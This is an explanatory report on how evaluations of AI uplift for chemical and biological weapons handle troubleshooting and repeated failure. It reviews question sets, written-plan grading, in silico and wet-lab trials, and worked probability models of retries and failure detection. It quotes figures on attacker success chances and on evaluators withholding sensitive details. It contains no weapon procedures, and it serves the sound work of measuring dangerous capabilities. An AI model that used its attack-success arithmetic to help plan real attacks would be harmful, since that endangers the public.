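# How evaluations of chemical and biological uplift from AI handle troubleshooting and repeated failure

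## What uplift means and where setbacks enter

Uplift is how much better a person or group performs with access to an AI model than without it. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers measure it for chemical and biological work because a model that helps a student with an experiment might also help someone make a weapon. Such work takes many steps, and people attempting it for the first time usually fail at some point. Whether they finish depends on how they respond to the failure, and evaluations differ widely in how much of that response they allow and how much they record.

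### A difference between two conditions

To measure uplift, an evaluator compares a group that works with the model to a control arm that works without it, usually with the internet alone. If a fraction p₁ of the first group succeeds and a fraction p₀ of the control arm does, the uplift is p₁ − p₀, though many reports give the ratio p₁/p₀ instead. The choice affects how large a result looks. The ratio is 2 whether the model raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, a difference of two percentage points, or from 40% to 80%, a difference of forty.

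*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, use it for any increase in human performance that AI access brings, while OpenAI has used it for a new model's gain over an older one, a comparison that involves no people. The proposed standard also notes that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, whereas a trial may find that access made no difference or made people perform worse. Its template for a sound claim therefore includes the population, task, outcome, period and comparison condition. Researchers also need to enforce the comparison condition, because control participants who quietly use a chatbot shrink the measured difference.

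Uplift is different from a model's own score on a test. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical virology with a focus on troubleshooting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, expert virologists scored 22% on portions of it, biology novices with AI models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. None of these scores measures uplift, which would require a comparison with similar novices who had only the internet. They do suggest that novices using a model often fail to give correct answers that the model could give alone, even allowing for the novices having used somewhat older models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise noted that although OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their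 own specialties, it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

### Whom the model helps

Evaluators usually have a particular kind of actor in mind. In company policies, this is most often a novice with little or no laboratory experience. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI defined its "High" biological and chemical capability level by whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

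Trained individuals may gain more. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that people with basic university training can ask a model more precise questions and judge its answers better, while specialists in the field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. An expert team can also pool skills and equipment, so it can act on information more easily than a lone actor. A state programme might see little relative improvement but still do more with it than smaller groups could.

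Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, but the main laboratory trials have recruited novices. This mismatch matters especially for studying setbacks, because a novice may not recognize a bad result, while an expert team will often spot it at once and be able to try again. Findings about novices are therefore weak evidence about expert teams.

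### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from question sets, in which evaluators ask a model fixed questions and check its answers against a key. OpenAI's report on the model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lists one called TroubleshootingBench, in which the model must find and fix real-world errors in expert-written laboratory protocols. Question sets become outdated quickly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer yield useful information about models, although a set of harder ones still does.

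Graded written plans cover more of the work. A person or a model writes out how they would do it, and graders mark the text against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a model to grade stepwise instructions for common laboratory procedures, and they name the order of steps as one thing rubrics handle badly. Writers can explain in a plan what they would do if a step failed, but no step actually fails while they are writing.

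In a computer-based (in silico) trial, people do the work without any physical experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved 57 novices. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who had a scientific background and some programming experience, took on longer coding tasks, typically one each. The longest tasks lasted up to 13 hours, and Scale AI, whose researchers ran the study, tracked progress every 30 minutes. Setbacks occur in such a trial, but when a program crashes, the user finds out within seconds.

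There are few wet-lab trials, in which people work with physical materials in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempt a task of about three days. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), mostly at the nonprofit Active Site, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another wet-lab study, by Anthropic, with eight people.

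Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from these different designs. The Scale AI trial found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but nobody can infer from that ratio how many more people would finish a task in the lab.

### The four parts of recovery

To recover from a setback, a person must be able to notice the failure, find its cause, choose a change, and try again within the attempt budget, meaning the number of tries that time, money and materials allow. The first three abilities make up troubleshooting. Few evaluations so far have measured troubleshooting and recovery from failure separately from planning and physical execution, and Chan and colleagues recommend that future ones do.

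Evaluators can measure whether someone notices a failure only if they don't reveal it first. A question that opens with a failed experiment and asks for the reason has already revealed it. In a proper test, an observer would record whether the person ran a check, what the check showed and whether they carried on regardless. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which sets AI agents to work in simulated copies of real laboratories, illustrates why it isn't enough to record only whether a check was run. Its error analysis separates runs in which the agent never carried out the planned experiment from runs in which it did but drew the wrong conclusion. In one run of the second kind, the agent repeated a growth test twice, got two low readings and still classed the sample as normal.

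The material also has to be realistic enough that a test-taker could miss something in it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, points out that everyday work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from figures selected for scientific papers may lack.

An evaluator must know the true cause of a failure to grade a diagnosis, and when the failure is spontaneous, perhaps nobody does. One remedy is to plant a fault. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest mislabelled samples or incomplete supplies, which people without AI might find hard to diagnose. The participant should also state the diagnosis before acting on it, because a lucky change can fix a problem that nobody has understood. In *LabOPBench* (2026), two experts reviewed three AI models' imperfect answers to 100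 questions on organic synthesis and sorted the errors by type. Of 257 error labels, 103 were for misreading or overlooking the evidence. Much of what looks like poor reasoning about causes may therefore result from the model not reading the evidence correctly.

Choosing a remedy is a separate ability from diagnosis, since someone can know what went wrong and still pick a poor fix. Testing it requires the proposed change and an independent way to tell whether it would work, either an expert's answer key or, better, a repeat of the experiment. The LabOPBench experts made the distinction such a test needs by keeping a separate category for errors of method that did not follow from a wrong diagnosis. Some evidence suggests that choosing a remedy is hard for models. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, reports that models do comparatively well at drawing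 conclusions from experimental evidence and worse when they need a sense of what an expert would consider the best or most likely approach.

A trial has to let participants retry. Los Alamos allowed its participants two attempts. With only one, an evaluator cannot tell who would have recovered from a failure and who would not. Extra attempts raise the chance of success even for someone who learns nothing from them, so the evaluator also needs a log of each attempt, the resources it used, and what the person changed before the next one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study outside biology, shows that this is feasible. Five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers, with and without AI agents, and the researchers kept detailed terminal logs and reported recovery from blockers as a separate result. The study was small, and the participants were also coauthors.

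Some AI benchmarks report a "best of k" score, the highest mark among k answers to one task. This resembles retrying but is easier, because the grader picks the best answer afterwards, whereas a person in a laboratory has to recognise which attempt worked and spend time and materials on every attempt.

### Why failures stay hidden

A programmer whose code breaks usually gets an error message, but someone working with cells or DNA handles small volumes of liquid that may look the same whether or not the last step worked. They find out only when something grows or an instrument gives a reading. In the Los Alamos task, the first two days generally ended with an overnight wait, and the next morning's growth indicated success or failure. Chemists face a similar problem, since a product can look right and turn out on analysis to be the wrong substance.

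Intermediate checks help, but each one covers only certain properties. Two of the ten Los Alamos participants passed every daily check on one of their attempts and then failed the final confirmation. Evaluators can call this an unnoticed failure, meaning an error that the person does not detect before continuing to later steps that build on it. Such a failure leaves less time for further attempts, because the time spent on the later steps is lost and the person then has to consider each of those steps as a possible cause. If a round of work takes two weeks to produce a result, an eight-week trial allows at most four rounds.

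The error may even come before the laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined an early choice that participants in the Active Site trial made on a computer. The original coding was based on the materials participants had requested, and by that measure 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any had chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that 27 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. The evaluators had also missed the failure, because they scored the request and not what happened afterwards at the bench.

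### Tacit knowledge

Much of the skill in spotting and fixing such failures is tacit knowledge, a term scholars since Michael Polanyi have used for know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a mentor. Written records capture part of it at best. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which studies what AI agents can learn from scientists' notebooks, uses traces such as a remark that a measurement looks unreliable, but explicitly does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down.

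Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could make explicit but often has not. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to groups whose members coordinate their expertise. Jia and colleagues also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire. They estimate that learning to recognise common problems with documented fixes takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years. These durations are their own judgement, and they are arguing one side of the debate, as their title shows. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, read the controlled laboratory studies as evidence that tacit knowledge remains a substantial barrier.

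Tacit knowledge also makes it harder to separate question sets from laboratory trials. SecureBio wrote its virology questions to test hands-on knowledge, and models answer them well. SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit partly because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. That could be true of expert judgement, but it can hardly apply to muscle memory, which a text answer does not provide.

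### Harmless stand-in tasks

Evaluators cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use stand-in tasks that call on similar skills with harmless materials. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria, and require that no probable failure by a participant create a hazard. This is a demanding condition because participants are expected to fail. The task should also be hard enough that few in the control arm complete it, and resemble what a plausible attacker would do.

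They also recommend that designers split the task into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. This makes it much easier to locate where people go wrong, but it also keeps an early error from affecting later work, because the participant starts the next segment with sound material. At Los Alamos, a technician had validated the task with the supplied materials beforehand, which spared participants another source of failure that someone working alone would face.

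Simulation avoids the physical danger. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which Sequitur Research asked the model to run a simulated project on three benign organisms. The project would have taken weeks in a real laboratory and included recovering from experimental mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift. A simulation is also limited to the failures its designers provided for.

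Evaluators withhold details because a published question or answer might help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models. It advises developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Outside readers then cannot check whether a question tests recall of a known fault or diagnosis of a new one.

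The loss of realism could bias a result in either direction. Trial participants have working equipment and tested supplies and don't need to work in secret, all of which make success more likely than it would be for a real attacker. But participants stop when the study ends, while a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

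## Pass-fail and sub-step scoring compared on one worked example

Two evaluators can report very different amounts of uplift from the same trial if they use different scoring rules. To illustrate this, we can use an invented task with five steps, where each step after the first needs the product of the one before. At every step, each person in the control arm has a 0.5 chance of success and each person with the AI model has a 0.6 chance.

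### One attempt at each step

Under whole-task pass-fail grading, only people who complete all five steps succeed. If the steps are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing another, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵ = 3.1% in the control group and 0.6⁵ = 7.8% in the AI group. The AI group's success rate is 2.5 times the control group's, but the difference is less than five percentage points.

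Sub-step scoring gives a smaller ratio than pass-fail scoring. If the evaluator supplies sound material at the start of every step, everyone attempts all five. People then complete 50% of the steps on average without the model and 60% with it, a ratio of 1.2. If work stops at the first failure, a person reaches each step only by passing all the earlier ones, so the expected share completed is (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5, where p is the chance of success at a step. This share is 19% without the model and 28% with it, a ratio of 1.4.

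Each added step multiplies the whole-task ratio by another 1.2, which widens the gap between the two scoring rules. With ten steps the ratio is 6.2, but the success rates are only 0.1% and 0.6%, so a trial of ordinary size would have too few finishers to detect the difference.

### Adding recovery

So far nobody has been allowed a second try. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that the person notices a failure, and k the number of attempts allowed at each step. An unnoticed failure ruins the run. To reach a second attempt, someone must fail the first and notice, which happens with chance q = (1 − p)d. They reach a third attempt with chance q², and so on. Adding up the chances of success on each attempt gives the chance of passing the step:

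s = p(1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1))

With five independent steps, the whole-task success rate is s⁵. If p = 0.5, d = 0.5 and k = 3, then q is 0.25, s is 0.656, and 12% of people finish all five steps. Raising p to 0.6 increases that share to 23%. Keeping p at 0.5 and raising d to 1, so that people notice every failure, increases it to 51%.

With one attempt, the formula reduces to s = p, so d has no effect. A model that only helped people notice failures would therefore quadruple the completion rate in a trial that allows three attempts per step but show no uplift in a trial that allows only one.

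| Attempts per step | p | d | Share of steps passed, each scored separately | Share completed, work stops at first failed step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | any | 50% | 19% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.6 | any | 60% | 28% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 74% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 68% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 94% | 82% | 72% |

Extra attempts also help less when people miss their own failures. When p and d are both 0.5, about 66 of every 100 people who start a step pass it within three attempts, 33 carry on after a failure they have missed, and fewer than 2 run out of attempts. Unlimited attempts would help only the people who run out, so they would raise whole-task success from 12% to 13%. If people notice every failure, 24% finish the task with two attempts per step, 51% with three, and nearly everyone with enough attempts. Hong and colleagues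 allowed unlimited attempts at each task within their eight weeks, but they also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a model's wrong or incomplete answers. Extra attempts would do little for novices who can't recognise those errors.

The formula gives every attempt at a step the same chance of success, but someone who finds the cause of a failure should do better next time. Suppose the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a noticed failure. Whole-task success then rises from 12% to 19% if people notice half their failures, and from 51% to 90% if they notice all of them. A model that is good at diagnosis may therefore add little for users who rarely notice their failures.

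### What a failed attempt destroys

The formula also assumes that a noticed failure wastes only that attempt and leaves the products of earlier steps intact. In a laboratory, a failed step may use up material that took several steps to make. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse both cases for AI agents attempting dangerous tasks. If each of n steps has a small chance p of success per attempt and the agent has B attempts in total, its chance of finishing is about (Bp)ⁿ/n! when it keeps its progress, but only about Bpⁿ when every failure sends it back to the start.

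Suppose each person in the five-step task has 15 attempts to use on any step and notices every failure. If people keep their progress after a failure, 94% of the control group and 99% of the AI group finish. These rates are higher than the 51% and 72% in the table because people can use attempts left over from one step on another. If every failure means starting the task again, 18% and 37% finish. The AI group gets the same help at each step in both cases, but its completion rate is about 1.05 times the control group's when people keep their progress and about 2 times when they have to start again.

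Whether a failure erases progress also affects what an evaluator can conclude from a model that never succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a test with four milestones in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure erases all progress, these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent would finish the whole task at most 1% of the time with a budget of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim only for budgets of up to 10 attempts.

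Tests of this kind start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, much as a laboratory trial might hand out sound material. The calculation assumes that the agent succeeds at least as often from a prepared state as it would after doing the earlier steps itself, and the test does not check this. *OmicsBench* (2026), which sets AI agents long bioinformatics tasks, offers some support for the assumption, since every agent set-up scored lower on subtasks that built on its own earlier answers than on subtasks that did not. But Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that milestone-based estimates of whole-task success were below the true rate for many realistic tasks, which they attribute to the method's restrictive assumptions. Combining step scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate whole-task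 success.

### When people differ in skill

So far, everyone in a group has had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt. Suppose instead that p is 0.9 for half the people and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but if people notice each failure, only 64% now complete a step within three attempts, compared with 88% when everyone has p = 0.5. Almost all of the stronger half pass, while 73% of the weaker half fail all three attempts.

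The general formula for the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], where E is the average over people. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies it to AI models making repeated attempts at a set of problems, at first assuming a perfect check on each answer (d = 1). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the gain from very many attempts depends on how many problems have a success chance close to zero. A mean pass rate cannot reveal that number because, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, it does not show how success chances vary across tasks.

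Over a whole task, differences in skill also have the opposite effect. If the same people are strong at every step, 30% of the group finish with one attempt per step, compared with 3.1% of a uniform group. With three noticed attempts, 50% of the mixed group and 51% of the uniform group finish. Retries therefore add 20 points in the mixed group and 48 in the uniform one. If people are instead strong at some steps and weak at others in no particular pattern, only 10% finish with three noticed attempts.

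Multiplying step scores can give a badly wrong whole-task pass rate when the steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that for two steps with chances p₁ and p₂, the chance of passing both lies between max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂. In its example of the upper limit, both steps depend on the same coin toss, so half of all runs pass both, whereas multiplication would give a quarter. For five steps at 0.5 each, the same reasoning allows any whole-task rate from 0% to 50%. Calculating the exact rate requires the chance of passing each step after passing all the earlier ones.

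The Active Site trial shows the size of the error in practice. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Hong and colleagues describe success at all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying their published task rates gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the control group, but 5% and 7% finished all three. One reason for the gap is that participants had to succeed at the first task before they could attempt the third, so multiplying all three rates counts the first task twice. Leaving it out raises the products to 2.9% and 2.2%, still well short of the observed rates. Results on the tasks were probably also correlated, because some people were better at everything and those who dropped out counted as failing whatever they had not done. The comparison is rough, since only nine people finished. The researchers had partly expected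 the tasks to be correlated. When planning the sample size, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between two of them, which raised their predicted completion rate for the control group from 13% to 18.8%. The statistical model that best fitted their results also allowed for differences in individual skill.

AI agents' successes and failures also cluster by task. In *OmicsBench*, between 15% and 24% of subtasks reached the passing score on the first attempt, and between 22% and 34% did so within three. If every subtask had been equally hard and every retry independent, between 39% and 56% would have passed within three attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also tested whether repeated attempts by AI agents are independent and found that they systematically are not. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes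 or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

### Olvera's chain argument

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera multiplies the chances of success at each step of building a bioweapon. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance, she writes, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. An unskilled actor without "very substantial resources" would therefore find it nearly impossible to succeed, and the odds would stay extremely low even if an AI model helped with some of the steps. The article is part of a series Olvera wrote for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. The first part, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, explains that she based the series on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience.

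Her arithmetic is right for a single attempt at each step, since 0.5⁷ is 0.8%. But if failures are noticed and each step can be tried up to three times, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole chain 39% of the time. The 50% is only an illustration, so 39% is no better an estimate of the real danger. It does show that the figure of under 1% depends as much on allowing no second try as on the number of steps.

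Olvera's conclusion still holds under any of three conditions. The first is that people miss many of their failures. If they notice only half, they have a 5% chance of completing all seven steps with three attempts per step, and 6% with unlimited attempts. Olvera gives reasons to expect this: checking is slow and carries its own risks, and someone who skips a check may discover the failure three steps later. The second is that a failure sends people back to the start, as she says a bad batch can. With 21 attempts in total and every failure noticed, they would then finish 6% of the time. The third is that one step is very unlikely to succeed. If its chance is 1% per attempt and the other six stay at 50%, three attempts at every step, with every failure noticed, give a 1.3% chance of finishing.

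Her exception for well-resourced actors fits the formula, since money can raise k, d and p by paying for more attempts, better checks and more experienced people. With four attempts per step and every failure noticed, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. If people miss half their failures, no number of attempts at each step can raise the chance above 6% per run. Resources would then have to make people more skilled or better at noticing failures, or pay for many complete runs.

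The claim about AI help depends on the kind of help. If a model raises two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the chain with single attempts triples but reaches only 2.5%, much as Olvera says. Help with noticing failures could affect every step. With three attempts per step, noticing all failures instead of half raises the chance of completing the chain from 5% to 39%. Olvera doubts that a model can supply this ability, because she thinks troubleshooting intuition comes from years of hands-on work. The disagreement is then about how much a model can raise d, the chance of noticing a failure, and multiplying step chances cannot settle that.

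*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an AI system that completed a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. If nothing corrected errors along the way, even one error per 10,000 steps would make such a run practically impossible, so error correction can make a long chain far more reliable than simple compounding predicts. But developers know the right answer to every step of the puzzle and can measure the error rate in advance, which nobody can do for unfamiliar laboratory work.

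### Alternatives to a single score

Weighting the criteria is one of several ways to keep more information than pass or fail while still emphasizing important steps. *Beyond pass@1*, for instance, weights each subtask by how critical it is. Weights make no difference if the model helps equally at every step, because the weighted average of five chances of 0.6 is still 0.6. They matter when help is uneven, but they still allow success at one step to make up for failure at another. Suppose a model raised the chance of success to 0.9 at each of the first four steps but misled everyone about the fifth, so that no one in the AI group could finish. With equal weights and each step scored separately, the AI group would still average 72% against the control arm's 50%. It would score lower than the control arm only if the fifth step carried more than 44% of the total weight.

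A stricter rule sets the whole score to zero if a critical step fails. If two of the five steps are critical, and people who pass both receive the share of all five that they completed, the expected scores are 17.5% and 27%. Their ratio is 1.6, which falls between the ratios from separate scoring and whole-task grading. METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied an extreme version of this rule to software written by an AI agent, where any one of several kinds of flaw made a submission unusable. The agent passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff reviewed a subset of its work by hand and found none of it usable as it stood. The rule's weakness is that a flaw someone could fix in minutes counts the same as one that would end the project. Graders who apply it to a single answer also cannot tell whether the writer would have noticed the mistake later.

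Recording the furthest step each participant reaches shows where people stop, and it detects help with early steps even when few people get past them. But the steps are rarely equal. In one of the Active Site tasks, the first recorded steps were to report having started and to request materials, while later ones required a correct product. Moving up one step on that scale can mean filling in a form or doing weeks of work. If the evaluator relies on participants' reports and does not test their material, someone who has not noticed a failure can also appear to be progressing.

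The people who reach later steps tend to be the stronger participants. In the mixed group with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, half pass the first step, 82% of the remainder pass the second, and 89% of those left pass the third. The pass rate rises because weaker participants drop out, but an evaluator might conclude that the later steps are easier or that people are learning. Researchers have had a similar dispute about AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a human would need. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that the success curves behind this conclusion could also arise if the risk were constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. Repeated runs help separate the explanations.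 In the five-step example, two attempts by the same person at the same step would both succeed 25% of the time if everyone had a 0.5 chance, and 41% of the time in the mixed group.

Time to success can reveal a benefit when both groups eventually finish at similar rates, but it misleads if the evaluator counts only finishers. With three attempts per step and p = 0.5, finishers who notice half their failures need 6.4 attempts on average. Finishers who notice every failure need 7.9, because they include people who recovered from failures that would have ruined the run if missed. The better troubleshooters look slower even though four times as many of them finish. Medians from real studies can be just as uninformative. In the Active Site molecular cloning task, successful participants in both groups needed a median of two attempts, but more than four-fifths of participants never succeeded. Hong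 and colleagues avoided the problem in their main time analysis by including people who had not finished and counting their time up to the end of the study. When few people finish, however, this makes the groups look nearly identical. On the same task, the averages were 41.8 and 42.2 days out of a possible 44.4.

Success within a fixed budget comes closest to a real actor's situation because it rewards noticing failures, diagnosing them and using materials sensibly, but the evaluator has to choose the budget. If people in the five-step task notice every failure and keep their progress, 3.1% of the control group and 7.8% of the AI group finish within 5 total attempts. The figures are 62% and 83% with 10 attempts, and 94% and 99% with 15. The difference is about 5 percentage points with 5 or 15 attempts and 21 with 10, so a trial that reports only one budget could easily miss most of the effect.

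*When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends reporting the expected cost per success, because a model that makes an attack a hundred times cheaper matters even if the success rate stays the same. Irregular proposes the measure for cyberattacks, but it also works for the five-step task, with cost counted in attempts. If people keep their progress and notice every failure, completing the task takes an average of 10 attempts without the model and 8.3 with it. If every failure means starting again, the averages are 62 and 30. If people discover failures only in a final test after all five steps, they rise to 160 and 64. These averages assume that people can keep trying through a run of bad luck. Someone in the control arm who has to start again after each failure and can make only 15 attempts has an 18% chance of finishing.

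## Written plans graded against a rubric

In the first controlled trials of biological uplift, people wrote down how they would carry out a task, and experts graded the text. No laboratory work was involved. Evaluators later replaced the human writers with models, and then most of the human graders.

### Early trials of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security graded each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational grades, so a weak grade in either pulled the score down. Teams with a model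 scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the p-value was 0.64, so the exercise gave no real evidence of a difference. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

The grades depended heavily on the grading procedure. Each expert first graded alone. The experts then met, the one who had given the lowest grade explained it, the one who had given the highest replied, and all of them submitted final grades. This process lowered grades by more than 0.50 points on average, over twice the difference between the groups. A shift that affects all plans alike does not bias the comparison, but it shows how uncertain the absolute grades were. Mouton and colleagues also concluded that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. With only 12 teams, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect of model access.

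OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks using the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. An expert graded the answers without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the grades, and a model checked them again. Accuracy was scored from 1 to 10, and a participant who left out a basic step earned nothing for the more advanced steps in that section.

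GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, although OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. Naming a primary endpoint, a trial's main outcome, in advance would have settled which result to accept. Unlike the students, the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from that or from their expertise.

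People with GPT-4 also wrote longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI could not tell whether these answers were really more complete, because people who search the web do not always write down everything they find. Any test that grades text has this problem, since graders can give credit only for what people write.

Meta relied on a similar exercise when it released its Llama 3 models. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, pairs of people had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, and experts graded four stages of each plan. The paper reports no significant uplift and concludes that release carried a low risk. All these null results concern models from 2023 and 2024. RAND soon published a different view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models could already guide motivated users,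 and they call for benchmarks based on the structure of the task.

### The Long-Form Tasks

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and each trial about weapons exposes more people to dangerous information. In December 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published an automated substitute in *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink. They wanted a test closer to a human trial than the short questions that most evaluators used. A model can answer short questions from memory without being able to plan or to guide someone through a complex experiment. Experts also invent most of these questions, so it is unclear whether a real user would need the answers.

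A Long-Form Task instead gives the model a high-level goal and asks for step-by-step instructions. The institute chose goals that take many steps, require tacit knowledge and are hard for non-experts. It expected a human expert to need several hours to write a perfect answer. In its published example, which is harmless, the model must explain how to genetically modify a petunia to resist a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants.

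Specialists write a rubric for each task, with levels from 0 to 10 that each include all the requirements of the levels below. A second model, the autograder, checks the levels in ascending order and stops at the first requirement the answer does not meet. Answers that score 5 or more count as "feasible", while lower-scoring answers lack something fundamental and would fail if followed as written. The higher levels require more laboratory detail and an account of what to do if the experiment goes wrong, so a model can earn credit for troubleshooting advice before anything has failed.

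Stopping the grading early hides differences between weak answers. Two answers that lack the same critical component may both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The autograder therefore also gives partial credit. It treats all requirements as a single list, awards 1 to 4 points for each one met, and reports the percentage of available points earned.

Pencharz and colleagues tested models with and without follow-up questions, because real users rarely stop at the first answer. In one version, the model received fixed prompts, with no scientific content, to revise its plan. In another, a second copy of the same model looked for inconsistencies and errors, and the first copy used this critique to improve the plan. The published results combine all the versions, so they do not show whether revision helped. The second copy also had no outside information, so it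 probably would not have caught factual errors that both copies were prone to make.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The autograder rated 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, compared with 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving Sonnet a set of relevant papers chosen by experts raised its end-to-end score by 30%, but outside information made little difference to o1-preview. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the plans the autograder had rated feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them.

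### How reliable the graders are

Many of the downgraded plans referred to one component only in generic terms, although the rubric required the writer to name it. The autograder tended to accept this, but the experts followed the rubric closely and did not. The autograder had graded every plan ten times and reported the median, which reduces random error but does not correct consistent leniency.

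The experts' grades may not have predicted success any better, because Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes much difference to the outcome. If it makes little difference, the rubric was too strict; otherwise, the rubric should state that a generic description is wrong. The researchers found such problems hard to foresee, and new ones tended to appear as newer models wrote more detailed answers.

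The experts regraded only plans that the autograder had judged feasible, so they could find undeserved passes but not undeserved failures. The autograder does fail some plans undeservedly, because it gives a low score to valid methods that the rubric's writers did not think of. It also sometimes credited a plan with information it did not contain, and it could not check facts. After several rounds of changes to the rubrics and grading prompts, its scores correlated strongly with the experts'. That correlation does not show that the autograder passed the right plans, because a grader that scored every plan two points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and still move many plans over the threshold of 5.

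Human graders also disagree. In the Amazon planning trial described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the researchers brought in an extra expert only when two estimates of a plan's chance of success differed by at least 30 percentage points, yet they treated an average difference of 10 points between groups as large enough to matter. Averaging over dozens of plans makes this defensible for comparing groups, but the grade of any single plan is very rough.

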